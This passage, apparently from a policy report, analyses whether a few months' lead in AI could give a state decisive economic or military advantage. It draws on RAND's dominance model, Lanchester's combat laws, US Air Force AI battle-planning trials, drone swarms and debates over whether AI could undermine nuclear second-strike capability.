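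The main objection is that a state may not know when to act, because a company can automate its research in private, whereas a nuclear attack is visible to everyone. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that developers use the relevant systems internally first, so a lot of automation could happen before outsiders notice. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a project that was no threat if it acts on suspicion. Sabotage also delays the leader only until it has made repairs.

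Both sides could instead agree to pause. Aschenbrenner considers this fanciful because either side could break out and race to superintelligence. Gan is more hopeful, but he finds the agreement gets harder to keep over time. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that cheated two years in would need only 5.7. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, and would have to spend more on monitoring. In his main example, both countries are better off keeping the agreement for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring cost half as much. These figures depend on values he assumed for each country.

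### RAND's model of economic dominance

A lead might also last because of the income it brings. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled a leader and a follower over 20 years. He calls an advantage decisive if economic feedback keeps widening the income gap until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

The model follows three gaps between the two sides: x, in the quality of their AI; z, in how widely they use it; and h, in the hardware that runs it. All are logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. A fourth gap, in other capital such as machinery and buildings, affects how quickly better AI raises income. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. After that, as long as hardware is plentiful, the yearly changes are:

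change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

change in h = μ·(income gap) + λh·h

A negative λ means that imitation and catch-up investment gradually close the gap. With a λx of −0.14, the quality gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ means that better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens on its own. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, ρ measures how strongly improvements in the AI widen its use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, hardware sets the limit and h replaces z in the first equation.

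Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of these numbers. The leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's in 2,024 of them, and Sytsma sorted those runs by which loop caused the gap.

| Loop | How it works | When the gap grows | Runs reaching 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | λx > 0 | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | Income buys hardware, which allows wider use and improves the AI | βμ > λx(λh + μ) | 80 |
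| Development flywheel | Wider use produces data that improve the AI, which widens its use | βρ > λx·λz | 2 |

The last two loops don't require an intelligence explosion, and the hardware moat can work even if the follower copies the leader's technology fairly easily. A follower with equally good models but far less hardware would use its models less, earn less and have less to invest. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article on the study, applies this to DeepSeek, whose efficient models narrowed the gap in ability but not in infrastructure.

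The follower catches up when imitation is stronger than these loops. One of Sytsma's examples sets all three λ values at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08, which exceeds λx·λz at 0.0225, so the gap would grow. When the leader runs short of hardware, the comparison changes. βμ is then 0.01, which is less than λx(λh + μ) at 0.015, so the gap stops reinforcing itself. A chip shortage can therefore help the follower if it limits the leader.

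The length of the head start had little effect on whether the follower caught up. The two sides converged in 20–24% of runs whether the leader began three or 24 months ahead. But lengthening the head start from three to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 39–46% to 58–62%, depending on how quickly capital adjusted.

This result follows from the model's linear equations, in which a gap's initial size does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. Even the smallest lead can therefore become overwhelming. The model cannot represent a world in which a six-month lead fades but a five-year lead lasts, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider plausible. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but would stop growing.

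The low share of converging runs also reflects the ranges he chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs, where the gap always grows. The two sides converged in more than half of the remaining runs. The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains as a lasting gap. Since λx stays constant for 20 years, the model leaves out what happens when the follower automates its research six months later. It shows what would follow if a lead compounded for decades, but not whether that would happen.

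Even on these assumptions, dominance takes years. In Sytsma's article, the median time to a 100-fold income gap is 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about ten years with one, although a few runs with one took only three. The follower therefore has time to respond, but its chances depend on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested a policy of slowing the leader's research and restricting its hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Starting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Sytsma simulates the policy by changing numbers in the model, and does not explain how a weaker state could impose it on a stronger one.

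Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and that it stays under its owners' control. His model has only two sides, so the follower cannot form alliances. He writes in the introduction that falling behind becomes "essentially permanent", but in the conclusion he says that later events could still change the outcome. The model measures only income, and he leaves open whether a state with 100 times its rival's income could turn that into military dominance.

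## Military planning and autonomous weapons

Analysts disagree about how quickly armed forces can use better AI once a company has built it. Anthropic expects this to take "weeks, not years" for new abilities in targeting or swarm coordination. The Cipher Brief, an American national security news site, puts China's lag at three to seven months and calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need "not months but years" to absorb AI.

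Anthropic's main evidence is that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases show that the army uses such models, but not how long it took to get them working.

The Cipher Brief may be right about the years and still be wrong about the lead. What counts in a war is the lead in the AI that each side has in service:

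lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + follower's absorption time − leader's absorption time

If both sides need two years to absorb a new model, a six-month lead in the laboratory becomes a six-month lead in the field two years later. If the follower needs only 18 months, the lead disappears, and if it needs one year, it fields each generation of AI six months before the leader does. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted by The Cipher Brief, similarly thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems.

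### Lanchester's square law

A lead of a few months in the field would probably make each weapon or unit slightly more effective. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that show how a slight edge can decide a battle. A and B are the numbers of units that two sides have left, and a and b are the numbers of enemy units that one unit on each side destroys in a given time. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, the losses are:

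dA/dt = −b·B

dB/dt = −a·A

The quantity a·A² − b·B² then stays constant throughout the battle, because its rate of change is −2abAB + 2abAB = 0. Side A wins if it is positive. The strength of a force is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. Thayer Watkins of San José State University derives the same measure by asking when both sides lose the same fraction of their units.

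Suppose two forces of 1,000 units fight until one is destroyed, and each unit on side A is 10% more effective. With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the constant a·A² − b·B² is 1,100,000 − 1,000,000 = 100,000. When B reaches zero, 1.1·A² equals 100,000, so A has about 302 units left. B loses slightly more units at first, which leaves it with fewer to fire at A. A's losses then slow, and the gap keeps growing.

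Numbers can replace quality just as easily. B cancels A's 10% edge by bringing √1.1 times as many units, or 1,049 instead of 1,000.

The table compares the square law with Lanchester's linear law, which applies to one-on-one duels and to unaimed fire into an area. Under the linear law, strength is effectiveness times numbers, so B needs 10% more units to offset a 10% edge in effectiveness.

| A's edge per unit | A's survivors, square law | A's survivors, linear law | Extra units B needs, square law |
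|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 218 | 48 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 302 | 91 | 4.9% |
| 20% | 408 | 167 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 577 | 333 | 22% |
| 100% | 707 | 500 | 41% |

The test scores discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much an eight-month deficit might matter in combat. If combat effectiveness rose in proportion to success on CAISI's average task, 90% for the leader and 42% for the follower, the leader's units would be 2.1 times as effective, and the follower would need 46% more units than the leader. On METR's flatter curve, where the leader succeeds 80% of the time and the follower 60%, the follower would need only 15% more. Both figures overstate the leader's advantage, because they assume that AI alone determines how well a weapon fights.

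The Strategist's *Geek of the week* gives an example in which numbers beat a much larger edge in effectiveness. In RAND's simulations of an air war over Taiwan, which predate today's AI models, American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones. By the square law, China needed about 2.2 times as many sorties to offset that advantage. It flew 3.7 times as many on the first day because its missiles had damaged or closed so many of the other side's air bases. China won a great many of the simulations.

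### How real battles depart from the law

The square law assumes that every unit is in range of the enemy, that effectiveness stays constant, that losses build up gradually and that neither side retreats or gets reinforcements. Retreat alone makes a large difference. If B withdraws after losing 300 of its 1,000 units, A has lost 268, and the 10% edge has had little effect.

The law has done badly in tests against historical data. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War. Neither the square law nor the linear law fitted well, nor did any version with constant effectiveness. With suitable coefficients, the various laws gave about the same result, so the data could not show which was right.

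Hartley and Helmbold (1995) tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The data did not fit a single battle with constant effectiveness. They fit three separate square-law battles, with a new one starting every six or seven days, but fit three battles with constant daily casualties just as well.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, including these two, and reports that none established the square law. Its author, the military historian Christopher Lawrence, runs the institute, which compiled the data for all nine tests. Other researchers ran eight of the tests without the institute's knowledge.

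Some historical evidence does support Lanchester's law. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports that an early study of Iwo Jima found a reasonably good fit with American casualties. An island with nowhere to retreat matches the law's assumptions better than most battlefields do. Another study predicted casualties in Korean War battles to within 1 to 13%, but only when its simulated units had to use the same tactics as the real ones. Lanchester did not expect the law to hold for ground combat and thought it suited air combat better, so it may describe fights between drones more accurately than it described Kursk.

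Some analysts raise the number of units to the power of 1.5, a compromise between the 1 in Lanchester's linear law and the 2 in his square law. The side with lower-quality units then needs 6.6% more of them to cancel a 10% edge in quality. Whichever exponent is right, a small edge in quality decides a battle only if the two sides are almost equal in everything else.

### Machine-made battle plans

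AI could also help a force by planning its operations. The US Air Force has tested this in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies get about two weeks to build planning tools. Officers and the tools then work on the same kinds of problem, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

| Trial | People | Machines | Quality of the machines' plans |
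|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | – | About seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people, but not all workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute | 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis still under way |

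The figures for the first two trials come mainly from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In DASH 2, the software produced plans about 400 times as fast as the officers did. Major General Robert Claude said some of its plans would have failed because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people. Both can be true, since the officers' plans also contained mistakes. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with an Air Force press release from a few days earlier that presented the trial as proof that people and machines can plan together.

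Most of the 400-fold gain disappears if someone has to check the plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, ten machine-made plans take just over ten minutes to produce and check, and three human plans take about 19, so the machines are about six times as fast per plan. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, far more than a staff could check.

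DASH 3 gave the strongest result on quality. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of those by American, Canadian and British officers. The comparison favoured the machines in several ways, as the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the officers unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval operations, about 20 pages of new documents, and little time. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

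Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for making an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing one instantly would shorten the process by only about 8%.

The MASH trial of May 2026 combined identifying what was happening, matching it with available forces, and generating courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain estimated that his team could do five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. This is one officer's impression, but it is close to the sixfold gain in the example with checking.

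The Air Force ran another DASH trial in July 2026, according to the photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In an article with the same title, Henley says AI significantly accelerated the work but gives no figures for speed or validity.

### Do better models win more?

The comparison that matters for a follower is between a stronger AI and a slightly weaker one, but all these trials compare people with machines. The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH 3, and its published results do not link a tool's score to the model behind it.

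The available clues suggest that careful engineering mattered more than the underlying model. The best tool in DASH 3 had the best-prepared data. In DASH 2, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A follower could make such improvements without a better model, just as better software around GPT-6 Astra raised its score on ARC-AGI-3.

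Faster planning alone gives the leader little advantage over a follower that also has AI. Suppose aircraft need two hours to reach a target. An air force whose staff takes 19 minutes to plan without AI strikes after 139 minutes. A leader whose AI tool plans in one minute strikes after 121 minutes, and a follower whose tool takes two minutes strikes after 122. The follower is therefore one minute behind the leader and 17 minutes ahead of the air force without AI.

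Better AI might find plans that neither people nor a weaker AI would think of. The trials could not show this, because they scored plans as valid or invalid and did not report which side would have won. The July trial focused on game theory, and Ohlund wants future ones to present ambiguous problems in which officers have to weigh trade-offs. If the Air Force let tools built on different models plan against each other in such trials, it could measure how much advantage a few months' lead in AI gives.

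AI may also change war games, but probably not at once. A senior Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform them "in the years to come" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

### Drones, swarms and small models

Weapons often cannot use the strongest AI models. The Cipher Brief writes that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives it access to the company's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons, sensors or equipment that troops carry. The US Army started a project called ARIA in March 2026 to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but it is at an early stage.

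A drone that has to find its target after losing contact needs a model small enough to run on its own computer. A lead in frontier models helps with this only indirectly, for instance if engineers use the large model to write the drone's software or to train the small one. Command posts have room for larger computers, and open-weight models have an advantage there because an army can run them on its own machines. Chinese forces can use DeepSeek's models to coordinate a swarm without depending on a company's data centre. A country that trails in AI may therefore be able to use a weaker model closer to the fighting than the leader can use its best one.

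Machine guidance may still create a threshold between forces that have it and forces that do not. A drone that guides itself can continue when jamming would cut off a remote pilot. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has shown how to integrate AI into autonomous drone operations and adapt it during battle, while the United States is still learning.

In a hypothetical case where jamming reduces piloted drones to hitting 20% of the time and self-guiding drones hit 60% of the time, 1,000 self-guiding drones score as many hits as 3,000 piloted ones. A follower with slightly worse guidance, whose self-guiding drones hit 54% of the time, needs only about 1,110 to match that. Expected hits equal the number of drones times the hit rate, so for drones that destroy themselves in the attack, a proportional increase in numbers makes up for a lower hit rate.

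Defences can sharpen the threshold, so that a small improvement turns a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose a ship can shoot down 50 drones before it runs out of ammunition, and an enemy launches 60. If 80% of them find the ship, 48 arrive and the ship stops them all. If better guidance raises the share to 90%, 54 arrive and four get through. But the enemy could get the same result with the worse guidance by launching 68 drones, eight more per attack. The deficit would be decisive only if the enemy could not make or launch the extra drones.

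Swarm coordination could have its own threshold if drones that share information can divide up their targets, while weaker software leaves several attacking the same one. If 100 drones each choose independently and at random among 100 targets, they leave about 37 untouched, while a perfectly coordinated swarm covers all 100. Without coordination, the attacker would need about 460 drones to leave only one target untouched. Coordination is therefore a large advantage, but dividing up a list of targets does not require a frontier model as long as the drones can communicate.

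### How fast armed forces change

The best-known argument for slow military change comes from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work also underlies Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about quick dominance. They studied electricity, a general-purpose technology that many industries use in many ways, and argue that such technologies affect military power broadly but after a delay, largely by making the wider economy more productive. States with a strong industrial base in the technology gain the most. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best model matters much less than how many chips a country has and how widely its companies use AI. Export controls could then affect military power more by limiting China's stock of chips than by delaying its models.

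Current obstacles at the Pentagon fit this argument. Estes says its biggest problem is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations, which requires clean data, secure computers, clear authority and connections to old equipment. Approving new software for classified networks can take months, so the DASH trials used unclassified data. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote from Los Alamos National Laboratory that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most important defence needs. They blamed a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement, and thought China's AI companies worked much more closely with its army.

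Political disputes can add to the delay, and can leave a state that has the world's best models unable to use one of them in its weapons. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. When it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

The best reply to Ding and Dafoe is that software can spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to replace machines and rewire buildings before they benefited from electricity, whereas an army that already has suitable computers, data links and procedures can switch to a better model without rebuilding them. It may take years to introduce its first AI system but only weeks to make the next upgrade. The Cipher Brief and Anthropic would then both be partly right. In MASH, the Air Force tested an "orchestrator", a program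 that lets it use tools from competing companies and replace them as better ones appear. If the orchestrator also works on classified networks, such quick upgrades could become routine.

War can also speed up the adoption of existing AI tools. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, reports that the US Air Force's special operations command used machine learning tools in combat. Its chief, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, said that "necessity had been the mother of invention". But the tools were already available, so the case shows faster adoption, not the benefit of a newer model.

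Generous and colleagues suggest that a state could also gain an advantage from AI before its army adopts it widely. AI might speed up the science behind weapons, and the state would need only one important discovery. They point out that at the pace of progress from 1994 to 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a gain that faster hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. In defence, AI might help, for example, to improve shaped charges, break codes and find new ways to detect undersea vehicles.

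As of November 2025, the three researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. A discovery in code-breaking could be useful almost immediately, because it needs only computers. A military would still have to test and manufacture a new explosive charge or sensor and train people to use it, and the side that was behind could use those months to make the same discovery.

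## Whether better AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A state with weaker AI may lose battles and fail to keep intruders out of its networks, but a rival will still find it hard to dominate it if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This ability, called second-strike capability, makes a first strike close to suicidal for the attacker.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether better AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage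 lets Washington dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital.

Many claims that AI could bring a decisive advantage therefore depend on removing the other side's second-strike capability. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors to find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As with his wider claim, he is more confident that this would hold with a lead of years than with a lead of months.

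### Why destroying most of an arsenal may not be enough

Suppose an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all N launchers is then p^N.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
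| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Against 10 launchers, raising the attacker's success rate per launcher from 90% to 99% turns a strike that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed. The defender can undo this by fielding 100 launchers, and the attacker then has to cut its failure rate tenfold again. If AI alone determined the result and improved as fast as it does on CAISI's tests, the chance of complete success would take 10 to 11 months to rise from 10% to 90%, about the same time as for the 32-step cyberattack.

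Real failures are not independent, because a decoy that fools the attacker's software once may fool it everywhere. If there is a 10% chance that a shared weakness like this makes the whole method fail, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%, however well the method works otherwise.

Analysts disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would mean little, since the other 10% would still devastate the United States. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, the threshold is a matter of degree, because every launcher destroyed reduces the expected damage. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*,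 from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an opposite, "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

### Silos and missile accuracy

Even without frontier AI, the underground silos that hold long-range missiles have become easier to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If each shot is independent, a 99% chance of destroying one silo required 49 warheads in 1985 and two in 2017.

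The two political scientists conclude that plausible strikes could destroy even 200 silos. If two warheads were aimed at each silo, two silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 13%. A third warhead per silo would raise that chance to 82%. A state that detects the attack in time can also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

Better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position produced these gains. Attackers already know where silos are, so AI would help little in finding them. States that worry about their silos rely more on mobile weapons.

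### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are generally the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds background noise. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, including sonar, detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites that may pick up a submarine's wake. It could also coordinate underwater drones. But software can analyse only what sensors record. Winter-Levy thinks that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most of today's have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Some sensors would have to sit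 in waters where the other side could sabotage them. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years.

By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike is physically possible but has so far been too expensive, and that AI could make the equipment cheap. Large constellations of radar satellites could look for the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers could detect even stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily and that tracking it continuously would take underwater drones.

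There is some historical evidence for both sides. Lieber and Press point out that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy replies that Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and that despite this the United States was never able to carry out a complete disarming strike. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay closer to home, where friendly forces can protect them. In an exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for considering American missile submarines vulnerable.

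### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to searching for these launchers, because the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers in public, which gives developers pictures for training. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Sensors have also improved since the Gulf War, when the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press note that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors.

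But a sighting soon goes out of date. If a launcher can drive at 40 km/h in any direction and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher may be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 km/h the circle covers about 2,830 square kilometres. AI could narrow this area by predicting the launcher's route, but faster image analysis would not shorten the missile's flight. The attacker needs either weapons close by or sensors that follow the launcher until impact.

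The defender has cheap ways to make tracking harder, and most of its countermeasures don't require the best AI. It can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, move them at night or under cloud, and drive them faster. If 90 convincing decoys accompany 10 real launchers, the attacker needs ten times as many warheads to cover them all. In a crisis, the defender could also destroy satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

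### Disabling command and control

An attacker could try to block the order to fire instead of attacking the weapons. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or aim anti-satellite weapons. It can do little against the deepest bunkers, which lie some 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit.

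Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no defenders, whereas nuclear networks are probably among the best protected anywhere. They use several kinds of software and different radio frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. An attacker would probably need lasting access, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it as the start of a nuclear attack.

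A cyberattack might still help by causing delay. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright but could help confuse them or reduce confidence in them, which would give the attacker more time to destroy launchers.

Even a state whose leaders are dead or out of contact may retaliate. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. An attack that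 silenced the General Staff could therefore help trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

### Missile defence

A first strike would not have to destroy as many missiles if a defence could stop the survivors. Suppose a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 single-missile launchers, and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile. The defence raises the chance that no missile gets through from 37% to 90%.

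Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel as evidence that defences can work. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of the 300 missiles. If a defence did equally well against 300 nuclear missiles, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be 5%. Defending the United States is also much harder than defending a small country. Missiles aimed at it travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within about half an hour and may come from unexpected directions.

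AI could predict the paths of incoming missiles, speed up decisions and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But it needs reliable data on decoys to learn the difference, and rivals have good reason to hide that data. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. The defender would still have to build the radars and interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an American proposal that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, or a bomb smuggled into the country.

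Pimpale again answers that AI would cut costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence could afford to outbuild the attacker.

Pimpale's figures do not show that costs would fall that far. At two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, production accounts for 31 to 51% of spending, and research and overheads for the rest. If AI made research and overheads free but left production costs unchanged, the $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale argues that AI would also make components cheaper and replace some of the engineers involved in production, but his example requires a hundredfold reduction.

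### Deception, and an attack nobody can rehearse

In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. The RAND researcher Edward Geist uses such forecasts to argue that better computers repeatedly fail to remove the uncertainty of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book, explains Geist's two reasons.

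Some of the data will be wrong, and an enemy will have planted part of it. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, but can test that theory only against the same unreliable data. Geist expects AI to help the side that is hiding, through what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as deception systems that include AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. However, Amadori and colleagues list fog-of-war machines among the technologies that believers in the dominance doctrine expect to favour the leader.

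Geist's other reason comes from computer science. Many different situations may fit the same sensor data, and the computation needed to identify the true one can grow faster than the available computing power. If that computation would take centuries, no AI, however good, could use it to plan an attack.

Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Typical situations may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This seriously limits Geist's argument about ordinary battles, but it matters less for a disarming strike, because the defender can try to create the difficult cases on purpose and an answer that misses one submarine may be useless.

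Testing also favours the defender, who can try its decoys and jammers on its own launchers. The attacker cannot practise destroying every submarine, silo and truck at once, and a trial of its malware on the real command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even a president who believed it might refuse to act, as American leaders did during the atomic monopoly.

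### A window before the rival adapts

Winter-Levy thinks the main question is whether AI advances turn into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Satellite constellations and missile defences would take years to build, and the rival would see them being built. Pimpale expects AI to cut hardware costs by the mid-2030s, and assumes the leader is far enough ahead that its rival's costs stay the same. But a rival only six to nine months behind would get the same savings six to nine months later.

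The most dangerous advance for such a follower would be a program that locates launchers using intelligence the leader already collects. It would need no new satellites, and the follower might not know that it existed. The follower's launchers could then become vulnerable within months. The follower could protect them again with decoys and new routes, but only if it suspected that the old ones no longer worked. The leader would still need enough weapons in position, a way to counter submarines as well as truck-mounted launchers, and confidence in a method it had never used.

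A very fast intelligence explosion could produce several such advances at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this might change their conclusion, and they want governments to prepare for it. However, they expect that testing, military planning and resolving political doubts would take longer than the technical breakthrough.

### Fear of losing the deterrent

A state may react to the threat of such a strike long before anyone can carry one out. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They add that rivals cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so they may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

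Even a small misjudgement of this kind can greatly change a state's estimate of whether its deterrent would survive. If a rival has a 90% chance of destroying each of a state's 10 launchers, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. If the state wrongly believes the rival has reached 99%, it will think the chance is only 10%.

The safest response for a state that fears for its deterrent may be to build more launchers and decoys, though this is expensive and may frighten its rival. Other responses increase the risk of an accident. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. The state may also let lower-ranking officers decide to launch if it fears losing its communications, or prepare to fire on warning alone if it fears losing its silos. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes an argument that smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively" before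 they lose their weapons.

Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and those that doubt it to take more. He admits there is not yet enough evidence to test this. His main example of the danger is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, and an officer who trusted it too much might not question its mistakes.

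Fear could also lead a state to start a preventive war or sabotage its rival's AI projects. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a nuclear war over a technology many of them regard as science fiction, but think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

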